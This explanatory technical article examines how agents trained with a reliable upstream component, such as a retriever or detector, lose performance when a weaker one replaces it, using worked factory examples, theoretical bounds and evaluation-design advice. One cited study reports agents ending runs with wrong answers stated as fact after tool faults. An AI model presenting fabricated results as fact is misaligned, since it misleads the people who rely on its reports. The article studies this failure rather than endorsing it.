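# Train-test mismatch in multi-stage learned pipelines: agents that depend on a component which is weaker in deployment than in training

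## What is a multi-stage learned pipeline, and how can its parts be worse in deployment than in training?

In a multi-stage learned pipeline, one machine-learning model works from the output of another. For example, a search agent is a language model that answers questions by writing queries and reading the results from a retriever, which is often a trained model too. A self-driving car may have a detector that turns camera images into labelled boxes around other vehicles, and a planner that steers by those boxes. Engineers often train the two models at different times and on different data, so the outputs the second model receives in deployment can be worse than those it received in training, or just different.

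The upstream model is the *component* and the downstream decision-maker is the *agent*. Suppose a factory makes metal castings, each either sound or cracked. For each casting in turn, a classifier takes an X-ray image and reports "sound" or "cracked". The agent receives the report and either acts on it immediately, by shipping or scrapping the casting, or first pays for a manual check that reveals whether the casting is cracked. A right decision earns a reward, a wrong one is expensive, and a check costs a small fee.

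The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, such as shipping when the classifier outputs "sound" and checking when it outputs "cracked". Its *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training language-model agents, defines return the same way. How much checking adds to the return depends on how often the classifier is wrong.

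Search agents face much the same choice, with a further search in place of the manual check. The agents in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) are prompted to issue one query per turn and wait for the results, and they averaged about two searches per question. The reward is usually simple. For example, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) starts from a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise.

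The same component can support good or bad decisions, depending on the policy that uses its outputs. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) froze the perception part of UniAD, a well-known driving model, and replaced only its planner. Each substitute planner received the tracked road users with six-second forecasts of their motion, a mask of the drivable area, a navigation command and the car's own motion, and returned six waypoints half a second apart. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 simulated runs. The best hand-written planner completed the route in 31 of those runs, using the same perception.

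### The component as an observation channel

Let s be the true state of the world and z the component's output. The component is then a probability distribution C(z | s), the chance of output z when the true state is s. For the factory classifier, two error rates determine C: how often it reports a cracked casting as "sound", and how often it reports a sound one as "cracked". *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes learned perception this way for several control problems, including an aircraft that follows a runway centreline by camera.

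C combines two things:

C(z | s) = Σₓ p(x | s) f(z | x)

Here x is the raw input, such as the X-ray image, and f is the trained model. The term p(x | s) describes how the world and the sensor produce inputs. A change in either p(x | s) or f changes C.

The agent never observes s directly. At time t, it has a history of outputs and its own actions, hₜ = (z₀, a₀, z₁, …, aₜ₋₁, zₜ), and its policy π(a | hₜ) gives the probability of each action after that history. Earlier entries matter because any single report can be wrong. If the last three manual checks all contradicted the classifier, the agent should trust the classifier's next report less.

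A decision problem of this kind is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, presents it as the model for agents whose observations are noisy or incomplete. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) applies the same framework to language-model agents and treats tools as part of the environment. The agent knows a tool only through its description and the observations it returns.

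A retriever or a detector plays the same role for an agent as a thermometer. But a thermometer's errors are fairly stable and easy to describe, while a learned component's errors depend on its training data and the inputs it receives, and they change whenever someone retrains or replaces it. Scarbro and Mangal add that a neural network's errors need not follow a simple form such as Gaussian noise, and that developers have to estimate them from a finite set of labelled examples.

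The component's error rates also enter into the best decision. An ideal agent keeps a belief b(s), the probability of each state given the history. After action a and output z, it updates that belief by Bayes' rule, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′:

b′(s′) ∝ C(z | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The factor C(z | s′) is the weight the agent gives to the component's output. Most trained agents never compute this formula, but their rewards in training depended on how reliable the outputs were, so the policy comes to fit the particular C that produced those outputs.

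### Inputs can shift while the world stays the same

*Distribution shift*, or dataset shift, is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it receives in use. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) describes it as a difference between the joint distributions of features and labels. The best-known kind is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used to label cartoons.

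In a pipeline, the agent's inputs can shift even when the outside world stays the same. The component produces each output z with frequency P(z) = Σₛ P(s) C(z | s). If the factory makes the same castings with the same share of cracks, P(s), but switches to a weaker classifier, P(z) will usually change. The search-engine experiments of Jin and colleagues likewise keep the collection of Wikipedia passages fixed and vary only the search method.

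This is usually worse than covariate shift, where the correct label for a given input stays the same (a cartoon cat is still a cat). A report of "cracked" from a weaker classifier is true less often than before. P(s | z) depends on C by Bayes' rule, so the right response to the same report may change. An agent that sees only reports may be unable to tell that this has happened.

A weaker component can lower the agent's performance in two ways. Its outputs contain less information about the world, and the resulting *information loss* would remain even if the agent had trained on those outputs. The *mismatch loss* is the further drop in performance that occurs because the agent trained on different outputs. Comparing performance before and after a component gets worse gives only the sum of the two losses.

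### Why developers train the stages separately

Part of the reason is that different researchers work on different components. Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) observed in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* that researchers usually trained and tested forecasters, which predict where other road users will go, on curated annotations rather than the output of real trackers. Look points out that the leading planners on nuPlan, a driving benchmark, likewise receive ground-truth object positions instead of a detector's estimates.

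A team that wants to reuse a module also has good reason not to train it for just one combination of other components. *QAgent* (2025), for example, presents its search agent as a plug-and-play module that should work with different search engines and different models for writing the final answer.

Training with the same components and conditions as in deployment can also be impractical. Jin and colleagues note that price, access or interface limits can rule out a search engine for training, which takes many queries, even where it suits everyday use. In driving, *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining for each new vehicle would mean collecting and annotating data for every arrangement of sensors. Practice in simulation is slow if the simulator must also generate the camera images. In that paper, one simulated drive took 17 seconds of computing with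 generated video and 0.9 seconds with recorded frames.

### Five causes of a gap

**The component was fitted on the agent's own training examples.** Suppose the factory has 10,000 labelled castings and uses all of them twice, first to train the classifier and then to train the agent on the classifier's reports. Those reports are *in-sample outputs*, outputs on examples that the classifier has already learned from, and they will tend to be too good. The extreme case is a one-nearest-neighbour model, which labels each item by copying the label of the most similar item in its memory. As Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, explain, such a model is perfect on examples it has stored, and that score is no guide to its accuracy on new ones. Their concern is inflated test scores, not a second model that learns from the first one's outputs,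 but an agent trained on those outputs would meet a flawless component that does not exist in deployment. (Cross-fitting, a way of splitting the data, is meant for this cause.)

**The agent was trained on ground truth.** In this case, the component plays no part in the agent's training. Xu and colleagues took LaPred, a forecaster trained on true tracks of other vehicles, and gave it tracks that UniAD had estimated from camera images. Its score fell from 0.588 to 0.123, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of that drop may be information loss, since the score is also lowered by vehicles that the tracker missed, whose paths no forecaster could predict.

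Their test with maps separates the two losses better. AgentFormer, another forecaster, scored 0.388 with true maps and 0.057 with a blank one. With maps that two other models had predicted from camera images, it scored 0.028 and 0.034, so it did worse with a roughly correct map than with none. After further training on each kind of map, it scored 0.341 and 0.361 with the predicted maps and 0.289 with the blank one, so the predicted maps did contain useful information. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) had earlier found a similar effect. A forecaster trained on true tracks did much worse on a tracker's output than one trained on such output. These models predict and do not act, so the figures don't measure losses in driving performance.

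**Someone substituted a cheaper or different component.** In *CuSearch* (2026), search agents trained with a simulated search engine and then used a real one. The method being tested, which selects practice runs by search depth, beat standard training by 11.8 points of exact-match accuracy with the simulator, but by 5.1 points (45.2 against 40.1) with the real engine. The paper concludes that some of the benefit depended on the simulator's retrieval distribution.

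Replacing a component in deployment does not always do much harm. Jin and colleagues found their agents generally robust to a change of search engine, and *SAGE* (2026) reports promising transfer from Wikipedia retrieval in training to Google Search in deployment.

**The component receives new kinds of input.** The model f stays the same, but p(x | s) changes. Zhu and colleagues took a publicly released detector trained on data from a six-camera car and ran it on data from a five-camera car, whose cameras were about 20 centimetres higher and had a wider view. Even with the correct calibration, its average precision on vehicles was 0.041 out of 1. The errors can also be systematic. A second detector was trained on data at two frames per second, and when it was run at ten frames per second, it estimated a median speed of 0.41 metres per second for parked vehicles.

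The team also tested planners in 16-second simulated drives. A rule-based planner succeeded in 89.7% of events when given the true objects and 71.4% when given the released detector's boxes. A learned planner's success rate fell from 56.8% to 48.0%. The rule-based planner had the larger drop even though it was not trained, so not every such drop can be attributed to a mismatch with training, although hand-written rules can also assume accurate boxes.

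**The agent's actions lead to states that the component handles badly.** Scarbro and Mangal call this *control-based shift*, in which a new policy visits different states but C(z | s) is unchanged in each state. They distinguish it from *deployment shift*, in which C itself changes. If the factory agent could ask for a second X-ray from an unusual angle, a policy that often did so would receive many reports on the images the classifier is worst at.

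Search agents are especially vulnerable to this because the agent writes the retriever's input. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Picture of Agentic Search* that the field built its retrieval systems, datasets and measures around human queries, and that agents query differently. Data on agents' queries were so scarce that the team assembled its own collection from three agents and two retrieval pipelines. It is harder to say how much this mismatch hurts performance. In *Agentic-R* (2026), a retriever trained for agentic search raised one search agent's accuracy by about 2.8 points over the general-purpose model it started from, but extra training of any kind might explain part of that gain. The mismatch can also arise when the retriever stays the same, because an agent's queries change as it trains.

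## Why does an agent trained on a strong component do badly when the component weakens?

In training, an agent learns how much to rely on its component. If a weaker component then replaces it, the agent keeps the same policy and acts on errors that a more cautious policy would have caught. This mismatch loss adds to the loss from having less information.

### Splitting the loss in two

Let J(policy, component) be the expected return of a policy when the given component supplies its observations. The comparison needs two agents trained by the same method, one on the strong component and one on the weak component. Then:

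information loss = J(strong-trained, strong) − J(weak-trained, weak)

mismatch loss = J(weak-trained, weak) − J(strong-trained, weak)

Adding the two terms cancels J(weak-trained, weak) and leaves J(strong-trained, strong) − J(strong-trained, weak), which is the strong-trained agent's total drop in performance when its component weakens.

The sum is correct for any pair of policies, but either part can be negative. The mismatch loss is at least zero if the weak-trained agent has found the best policy for the weak component, because no other policy can beat it there. The information loss is at least zero if the strong-trained policy is the best for its component and the weak outputs are a *garbling* of the strong ones, meaning that adding random errors to the strong outputs would reproduce the weak ones. An agent with the strong component could then add those errors itself and copy the weak-trained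 agent, so it can do at least as well.

Training often fails to reach the best policy, and the mismatch loss can then be negative. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* compared search agents trained on a widely used copy of Wikipedia, which lacked many relevant documents, with agents trained on a repaired copy. Agents trained on the incomplete copy scored 2 to 6 points lower on the same tests. The incomplete copy lacked the evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, so training probably rewarded some answers that the model already had in memory. Removing those questions from training almost eliminated the gap.

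### The factory example in numbers

Suppose a right decision about a casting earns 1 and a wrong one costs 4. A manual check costs 0.3 and always leads to the right decision, so checking first earns a certain 0.7. To keep the arithmetic simple, let half the castings be cracked and let the classifier be equally accurate on both kinds, so that every report is right with the same probability p. An agent that trusts the report, by acting on it without a check, earns on average

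p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is more than 0.7 only if p is above 0.94. So an agent trained with a classifier that is right 98% of the time learns to trust it, while an agent trained with one that is right 85% of the time learns to check every casting.

| Classifier in training | Learned policy | Return with the 98% classifier | Return with the 85% classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% accurate | trust the report | 0.90 | 0.25 |
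| 85% accurate | check every casting | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the 85% classifier replaces the 98% one, the trusting agent's return drops by 0.65. The information loss is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, and the mismatch loss is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. Matched training would therefore have avoided about two-thirds of the drop.

The split between information loss and mismatch loss depends on how far the accuracy falls. At 95%, trusting the report earns 0.75 and is still the best policy, so the whole drop of 0.15 is information loss and retraining would not help. Below 94%, the information loss stays at 0.20, because an agent with matched training can always earn 0.7 by checking. The mismatch loss is 0.7 − (5p − 4), which grows by 0.05 for each further percentage point of accuracy lost. At 80% accuracy the trusting agent earns nothing on average, and below that its return is negative.

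Jin and colleagues trained search agents with a keyword search method and with two versions of a neural retriever, then swapped the engines at test time. The agents generally coped with the change. This may be partly because the same way of searching is best with every engine, in which case there is no mismatch loss, however much the engines differ in quality.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) looks for this kind of tolerance in general, as the largest change in the observation model at which a fixed policy still reaches a required return. For a required return of 0.7, the trusting agent can tolerate a fall of at most four percentage points, from 98% to 94%.

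In a real factory, cracked castings would be rarer, and the agent would need to apply the 94% threshold to each kind of report separately. If one casting in ten is cracked and the classifier misclassifies 2% of both sound and cracked castings, a report of "sound" is right more than 99% of the time, but a report of "cracked" is right only about 84% of the time. The best policy is then to ship castings reported as sound and check those reported as cracked.

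*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports all four success rates for a language-model agent on simulated food-delivery tasks. An agent trained in clean conditions succeeded in 21.25% of attempts in clean conditions and 16.00% in noisy ones. An agent trained with noise scored 22.25% and 21.50%. The clean-trained agent's 5.25-point drop combines an information loss of −0.25 points and a mismatch loss of 5.50, so mismatch accounts for all of it. But the noise affected the users' instructions as well as the tools' outputs. Training with noise also seems to have made the agent slightly better in general, since it did better in clean conditions too, and that adds to the apparent mismatch loss.

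Mismatch can also keep an agent from earning more when the component improves. An agent trained with the 85% classifier checks every casting, so after an upgrade to 98% it still earns 0.7 when it could earn 0.9. Nobody may notice, because the return has not fallen. In this example, excess caution loses at most the 0.3 fee per casting, whereas trusting a classifier that is right half the time earns 2.2 less per casting than checking.

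*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a related experiment in which agents were trained with tool calls that failed at random, then tested without failures. Low failure rates in training made little difference, but agents trained with a 10% failure rate did clearly worse. They may have become too cautious, but failed calls also spoil some of the attempts an agent learns from, which could also explain the result.

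### What the agent never learns to do

Reinforcement learning makes an action more frequent if it earns more reward than the alternatives. With the 98% classifier, checking earns 0.2 less on average than trusting the report, so training makes the agent check less often until it hardly ever does.

Checking is a single action in the factory, but for a search agent it is more of a skill. The agent has to write a query that could contradict its first result, compare the passages and decide which of them is right. If its retriever almost always returned the right passage in training, the agent had little chance to practise this and got little reward for it. It may therefore do badly with a weaker retriever even if someone tells it to be careful.

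Language-model agents tend to accept what their tools return. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They replaced the relevant part of each tool's output with false but plausible content. On average, the models repeated the false content in their final answers in 68.0% of cases with web search, 40.1% with the summariser and 35.5% with the code runner. The rates were still 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% on items the models answered correctly without any tool.

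When two Qwen models gave the code runner's wrong number as their answer, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the right number in 64% to 73%. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the same numbers came as information from the user. This suggests a tendency to defer to the code runner in particular, although the two conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the agent could call tools. The comparison used the models as their developers released them, so it cannot show whether training with reliable tools caused this tendency.

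Such deference can make an agent do worse than it would with no search results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received good search results, misleading results or none, keeping the prompt and available actions the same. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with good results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with passages from the wrong pages. It scored 9.5 when the wrong passages were closer to the topic.

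An agent trained on the bad search results could have learned to ignore them and score about 22.3. The score fell by 40.1 points when wrong pages replaced good results, so missing information accounts for at most 22.5 of those points and misplaced trust for at least 17.6. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 52.7 without results and 2.8 with misleading ones. As in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the models had not trained on the good version of the tool, so the 17.6 points measure the harm from a poor policy in general, not specifically from one learned with good results.

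Besides checking by other means, an agent can query the component again. Suppose a second X-ray costs 0.1 and the classifier's errors on two images of the same casting are independent. Two matching reports from the 85% classifier are right 97% of the time, so the agent can trust them and pay for a manual check only when the reports disagree. This policy earns 0.71, slightly more than checking every casting. With the 98% classifier it earns 0.89, slightly less than trusting a single report, so querying again is worth learning only with the weaker classifier. It also helps only if the errors are independent, which they often aren't for a search engine, since repeating a query that returned the wrong passage will usually return the same passage.

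One part of *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents try again after a failure. An agent's first tool call always returns an error, such as a timeout, and the agent gets credit if it then makes a correct call. The team trained a small model on tasks with typing errors, distracting extra tools and misleading tool descriptions, and compared it with a model trained by the same method on clean tasks. The two did about equally well in clean conditions (64.3% and 63.8%). When tool calls failed, the model trained on flawed tasks recovered about 27% of the performance lost to the failures, though it had met no such failures in training. The team suggests that it had learned to retry more persistently.

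*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with deliberate tool faults, for a total of 2,100 runs. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs, and 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Faults that returned partial data caused the most fabrication, up to 38%, while agents mostly admitted failure when a tool refused outright. A timeout comes with an error message, but a weakened classifier's wrong reports look just like its right ones, so its errors are closer to the partial data.

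An agent also has to decide when to stop gathering evidence. One report from the 98% classifier is enough, but the 85% classifier requires two matching reports. In simulated retail tasks, the agent that Chen and colleagues trained without noise made 7.4 tool calls per task in clean conditions and 13.7 in noisy ones. The agent trained with noise made 6.7 and 11.4. It also succeeded more often in noisy conditions (36.4% against 31.8%), so it didn't make fewer calls just because it gave up sooner.

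### How errors compound over a long task

Agents usually make many decisions in a row, so errors compound. If a task takes ten steps, a single error ends it, and the agent trusts every report, the agent completes the task with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, with the strong classifier and 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, with the weak one. A 13-point drop in accuracy per step therefore lowers the completion rate by about 62 points.

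*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) expresses the same relationship in terms of task length. If an agent succeeds at each step independently with probability p and never corrects an error, it has probability s of completing a task of H = ln s / ln p steps. With 98% per-step accuracy, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. With 85%, that length falls to about 4 steps.

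Compounding also increases the share of the loss that comes from mismatch. Suppose every right decision in a ten-step run earns 1, as before, and a wrong decision costs 4 and ends the run. The trusting agent earns 8.23 on average with the 98% classifier and 1.34 with the 85% one, while an agent that checks every casting earns 7. The information loss is the drop from 8.23 to 7, or 1.23, and the mismatch loss is the drop from 7 to 1.34, or 5.66. Mismatch therefore accounts for 82% of the total drop, compared with 69% for a single casting.

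An early mistake now forfeits all the later rewards, so the classifier must be more accurate for its reports to be worth trusting. At the first of the ten steps, the required accuracy rises from 94% to about 97.5%. A drop in accuracy from 98% to 97% would be harmless for a single casting, but here it makes trusting the reports the wrong policy.

Real agents do not follow the simple formula exactly. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points out that four independent steps with an 80% chance of success give only a 41% chance of completing all four, so a low score on a long task does not by itself show any special difficulty with long tasks. But it also cites an experiment with chains of software bugs that did show such a difficulty. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes, because their errors made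 the later steps harder.

The agent can recover from other errors. In the HotpotQA experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that got a misleading result early in its search and good results afterwards scored 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it scored when all the results were good. Errors compound most when the component keeps failing or when the agent cannot undo an early mistake.

### A general bound, and why it is of little use here

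We can put an upper bound on the damage from a weaker component without knowing the task in detail. Suppose the task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let e be the largest *total variation distance* between the two components' output distributions in any state. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For the two classifiers, e is 0.98 − 0.85 = 0.13.

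Now run the same policy twice from the same starting state, once with each component, and use the same random draws in both runs as far as possible. While the two runs have the same history and state, one can arrange the draws so that the next outputs differ with probability at most e. The probability that the runs have separated by step t is therefore at most te. Until they separate, they collect the same rewards. Afterwards, the rewards at each step can differ by at most 1. The expected difference in reward at step t is then at most te, and adding up the steps gives

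|J(policy, strong) − J(policy, weak)| ≤ e + 2e + … + He = eH(H + 1)/2

In the ten-step task, where the reward is 1 for completion and 0 otherwise, this bound is 0.13 × 55 = 7.15. The return always lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot change by more than 1. The bound is therefore *vacuous*, meaning it rules nothing out. The actual change was 0.62.

The bound is so loose partly because it allows for a reward at every step, while this task gives one only at the end. Keeping only the final term, He, gives 1.3, which is still vacuous. The other reason is that adding e at every step counts some runs more than once, even though a run can separate only once. The probability of separating within ten steps is at most 1 − (1 − e)¹⁰, or 0.75, which is no longer vacuous and is fairly close to 0.62.

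The argument is a version of the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for agents that learn a model of their environment. Under this lemma, any policy earns nearly the same return in two environments whose transition probabilities and rewards are close enough. Kearns and Singh used it to work out how often an agent must visit a state before its estimates are good enough to plan with.

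*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual form of the lemma has the same double-counting problem and proves a version that cannot be improved. In the notation used here, the usual bound for a fixed number of steps is eH(H − 1)/2 when the rewards are the same. It has H − 1 where the bound above has H + 1 because a change in the transitions affects rewards only from the next step onwards, while a wrong report can affect the very next action.

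Kearns and Singh also assumed that the agent observes the true state. When the component is imperfect, the agent's whole history has to replace the state. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) includes such a bound, which sums the differences between the distributions of the next observation, averaged over the histories that the policy actually produces. The averaging matters because even a large weakness on certain inputs does no harm if the policy never leads to them.

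All these bounds apply to the whole drop for a fixed policy. By Lobel and Parr's argument, the mismatch loss alone is at most twice the bound, provided that each agent has the best policy for its own component. Switching from the weak component to the strong one changes the weak-trained agent's return by at most the bound. With the strong component, the strong-trained agent does at least as well as the weak-trained agent, and switching back to the weak component changes the strong-trained agent's return by at most the bound. For a single casting, where the rewards span 5 units instead of 1, the bound on the whole drop is 5 × 0.13 = 0.65, which equals the drop in the example. The limit on the mismatch loss is 1.3, while the actual loss is 0.45.

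Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, derive bounds on the mismatch loss directly for POMDPs. They treat two cases separately. In one, the controller uses a policy designed for the wrong model but updates its beliefs with the right one. In the other, it uses the wrong model for both the policy and the belief updates.

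In the factory, the best rule for a single casting is "check unless at least 94% sure", with either classifier. An agent that followed this rule and knew the new classifier's error rates would be 85% sure after each report, so it would check and have no mismatch loss. The agent trained with the 98% classifier has no separate estimate of reliability to update, because its policy goes straight from the report to the action. An accurate confidence score with each report could supply that estimate, but only to an agent that had learned to use it.

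## How can one measure how much of a loss is due to mismatch?

A *train-by-test grid* sets out the results needed to separate information loss from mismatch loss. It has a row for each component used in training and a column for each component used in testing. This is the factory's grid with a third classifier added, one that is right 95% of the time:

| Classifier in training | Tested with 98% | Tested with 95% | Tested with 85% |
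|---|---|---|---|
| 98% accurate | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 95% accurate | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 85% accurate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Each agent on the diagonal works with the classifier it trained on. The information loss is the drop from 0.90 to 0.70 between two diagonal cells, and the mismatch loss is the difference between 0.70 and 0.25 within the same column.

The first two rows are identical because both agents learn to trust every report. It helps to test several levels of quality, because a team that tested only the 98% and 95% classifiers would find no mismatch loss and might conclude, contrary to the third column, that its agent copes well with weaker components.

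The bottom-left cell, where the agent trained with the weak component is given the strong one, shows whether that agent is better in general, as the noise-trained agent of Chen and colleagues seemed to be.

### A grid for search agents

Researchers have filled in such grids for sentence parsers, and Jin and colleagues have done so for search engines. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* contains a grid for the complete and incomplete copies of Wikipedia, with four reinforcement-learning algorithms. Each score is the percentage of answers that match exactly, averaged over five sets of questions. The last two columns are differences between these scores.

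| Algorithm | Trained complete, tested complete | Trained complete, tested incomplete | Trained incomplete, tested complete | Trained incomplete, tested incomplete | Information loss | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.5 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 36.2 | 13.3 | −3.7 |
| GiGPO | 47.2 | 37.8 | 44.1 | 36.9 | 10.4 | −0.9 |
| IGPO | 49.1 | 40.5 | 43.7 | 36.4 | 12.7 | −4.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6 | 35.6 | 42.6 | 35.8 | 8.9 | 0.2 |

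Matched training did not help here, and with two of the algorithms it cost about 4 points, probably because of the unanswerable training questions.

Even so, agents may adapt to the corpus they train on. With every algorithm, the advantage of training on the complete copy was 1.3 to 2.2 points smaller in tests on the incomplete copy than in tests on the complete one. This is weak evidence for a mismatch effect, because all differences between agents tend to shrink when the evidence for many answers is missing.

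### What has to be the same in every row

The agents in a grid should differ only in the component they trained with, so they need the same starting model, training tasks, training method and amount of training. Otherwise, the cause of a difference between them is unclear, as with two models tested by Zhou and colleagues. When tool calls timed out, one model, apparently trained to imitate examples from clean tasks, fell from 59.8% accuracy to 3.5%. The other, trained by reinforcement learning on flawed tasks, fell only from 64.3% to 54.8%. Its smaller drop could come from the training method or from the flawed tasks.

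The training method seems to affect how much accuracy an agent loses to mismatch. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) exposed agents trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning to the same changes in instructions and tool descriptions. The agents trained by reinforcement learning lost less accuracy, while those trained by imitation became more dependent on exact wording the longer they trained.

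Equal training time is not quite enough for a fair comparison, because agents can get worse if they train too long. In one set of runs in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, performance mostly peaked in the first half of training. Researchers should therefore choose the best version of each agent by the same rule, using validation tasks and the component that agent trained with. Choosing the version of the strong-trained agent that does best with the weak component would give that agent some of the benefit of matched training.

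Each row also needs several training runs with different random seeds. The same paper reports scores of 39.6, 44.9, 44.9, 40.5 and 39.5 for one type of agent trained with batch sizes of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. The scores don't rise or fall steadily with batch size, so part of the 5.4-point spread may be chance. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, and adding test tasks does not reduce it. Averaging five runs per row reduces it to 1.3 points.

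### How many test tasks are enough?

Suppose one agent succeeds on 30% of tasks and another on 35%. A single pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for the first agent and 0.2275 for the second. If each agent gets its own n independent tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.21 + 0.2275) / n)

A common rule of thumb is that a difference should be at least two standard errors. Setting two standard errors equal to 0.05 gives n = 4 × 0.4375 / 0.05² = 700 tasks per agent.

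Even then, the experiment would miss the difference about half the time, since the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of tasks that accounts for the chance of detection. For an 80% chance, the factor of 2 standard errors becomes 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8, and the number of tasks rises to about 1,370.

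Giving both agents the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because some tasks are hard for both and that part of the variation cancels out. If the two agents' results have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves. About 350 tasks are then enough for the difference to equal two standard errors, and about 690 give an 80% chance of detecting it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) concludes that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

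Repeating each task is less useful than adding new ones, because repetition averages out the randomness in an agent's answers but not the luck of which tasks are in the test. Treating repeated samples as independent makes the estimated standard error too small, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models. Treating related tasks as independent has the same effect. Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions per passage. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

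### Why corrupting a finished agent's inputs is not enough

Many robustness tests take a finished agent, corrupt its inputs and record how far its performance falls. This fills in only one row of the grid of training and test conditions. Separating the loss due to mismatch from the loss due to the poorer inputs themselves also requires a control agent trained under the corrupted conditions.

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 finished models this way on customer-service tasks, everyday errands and questions that require search. One kind of noise affected the user's instructions, for example by making them contradictory, and the other made tool outputs missing, incomplete, wrong or misleading. A language model wrote the noise, using a prompt that the team had tuned to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while leaving the tasks solvable.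 Each model tried every task four times.

Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, and tool noise did more harm than user noise. On the customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate was 0.81 without noise, 0.72 with user noise and 0.61 with tool noise. Because the team chose the noise to be harmful, these drops may be larger than a merely weaker component would cause.

The information loss remains even when the tasks stay solvable. The factory agent can decide every casting correctly with either classifier by paying for checks, but the weaker classifier still costs it 0.20 per casting.

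Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning models often treated noise as meaningful and built elaborate arguments on it. They attribute this to training on data that developers had cleaned of noise. That explanation is plausible, but they did not compare any model with a version of itself trained on noisy data. Chen and colleagues later trained agents on noisy data and tested them on this benchmark.

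In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed four kinds of input: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, and the descriptions of tools. They altered each in three ways, by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making something incorrect, which gives twelve kinds of change. Ten models each attempted 25 professional tasks, such as investment banking work, and 25 tasks in ordinary software. Each model ran the original and the twelve altered versions of every task once.

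The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the software tasks, relative losses of 21.8% and 26.4%. Every model scored lower on both sets, so the overall drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparisons between individual models are much less certain, because the 300 altered runs cover only 25 tasks and so are not independent.

The team then read 30 cases in which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on the original task and failed on an altered version. Of these, 27 contained no remark by the model that a value or conclusion might be wrong, two contained a passing doubt, and in one the model stated a problem but then gave up. None included a suggestion by the model that its instructions, context or tools had changed. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer.

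Unchecked inputs often accompany failure in these cases, but the cases don't show how often the model checks its inputs in general, because the sample excludes runs in which it detected the problem and recovered. Some of the failures may also be due to chance, since each version had only one run. The study trained no agents, so it cannot establish that training on clean inputs led the model to accept inputs without checking them, or that training on altered inputs would make it check more. The changes also affected instructions and tool descriptions, whereas a weaker retriever or classifier would change the results it returns.

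One smaller result is closer to the case of a weakened component. For Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5 points. Xu, Han and colleagues point out that a false description causes no error message. Each group had only about 20 cases.

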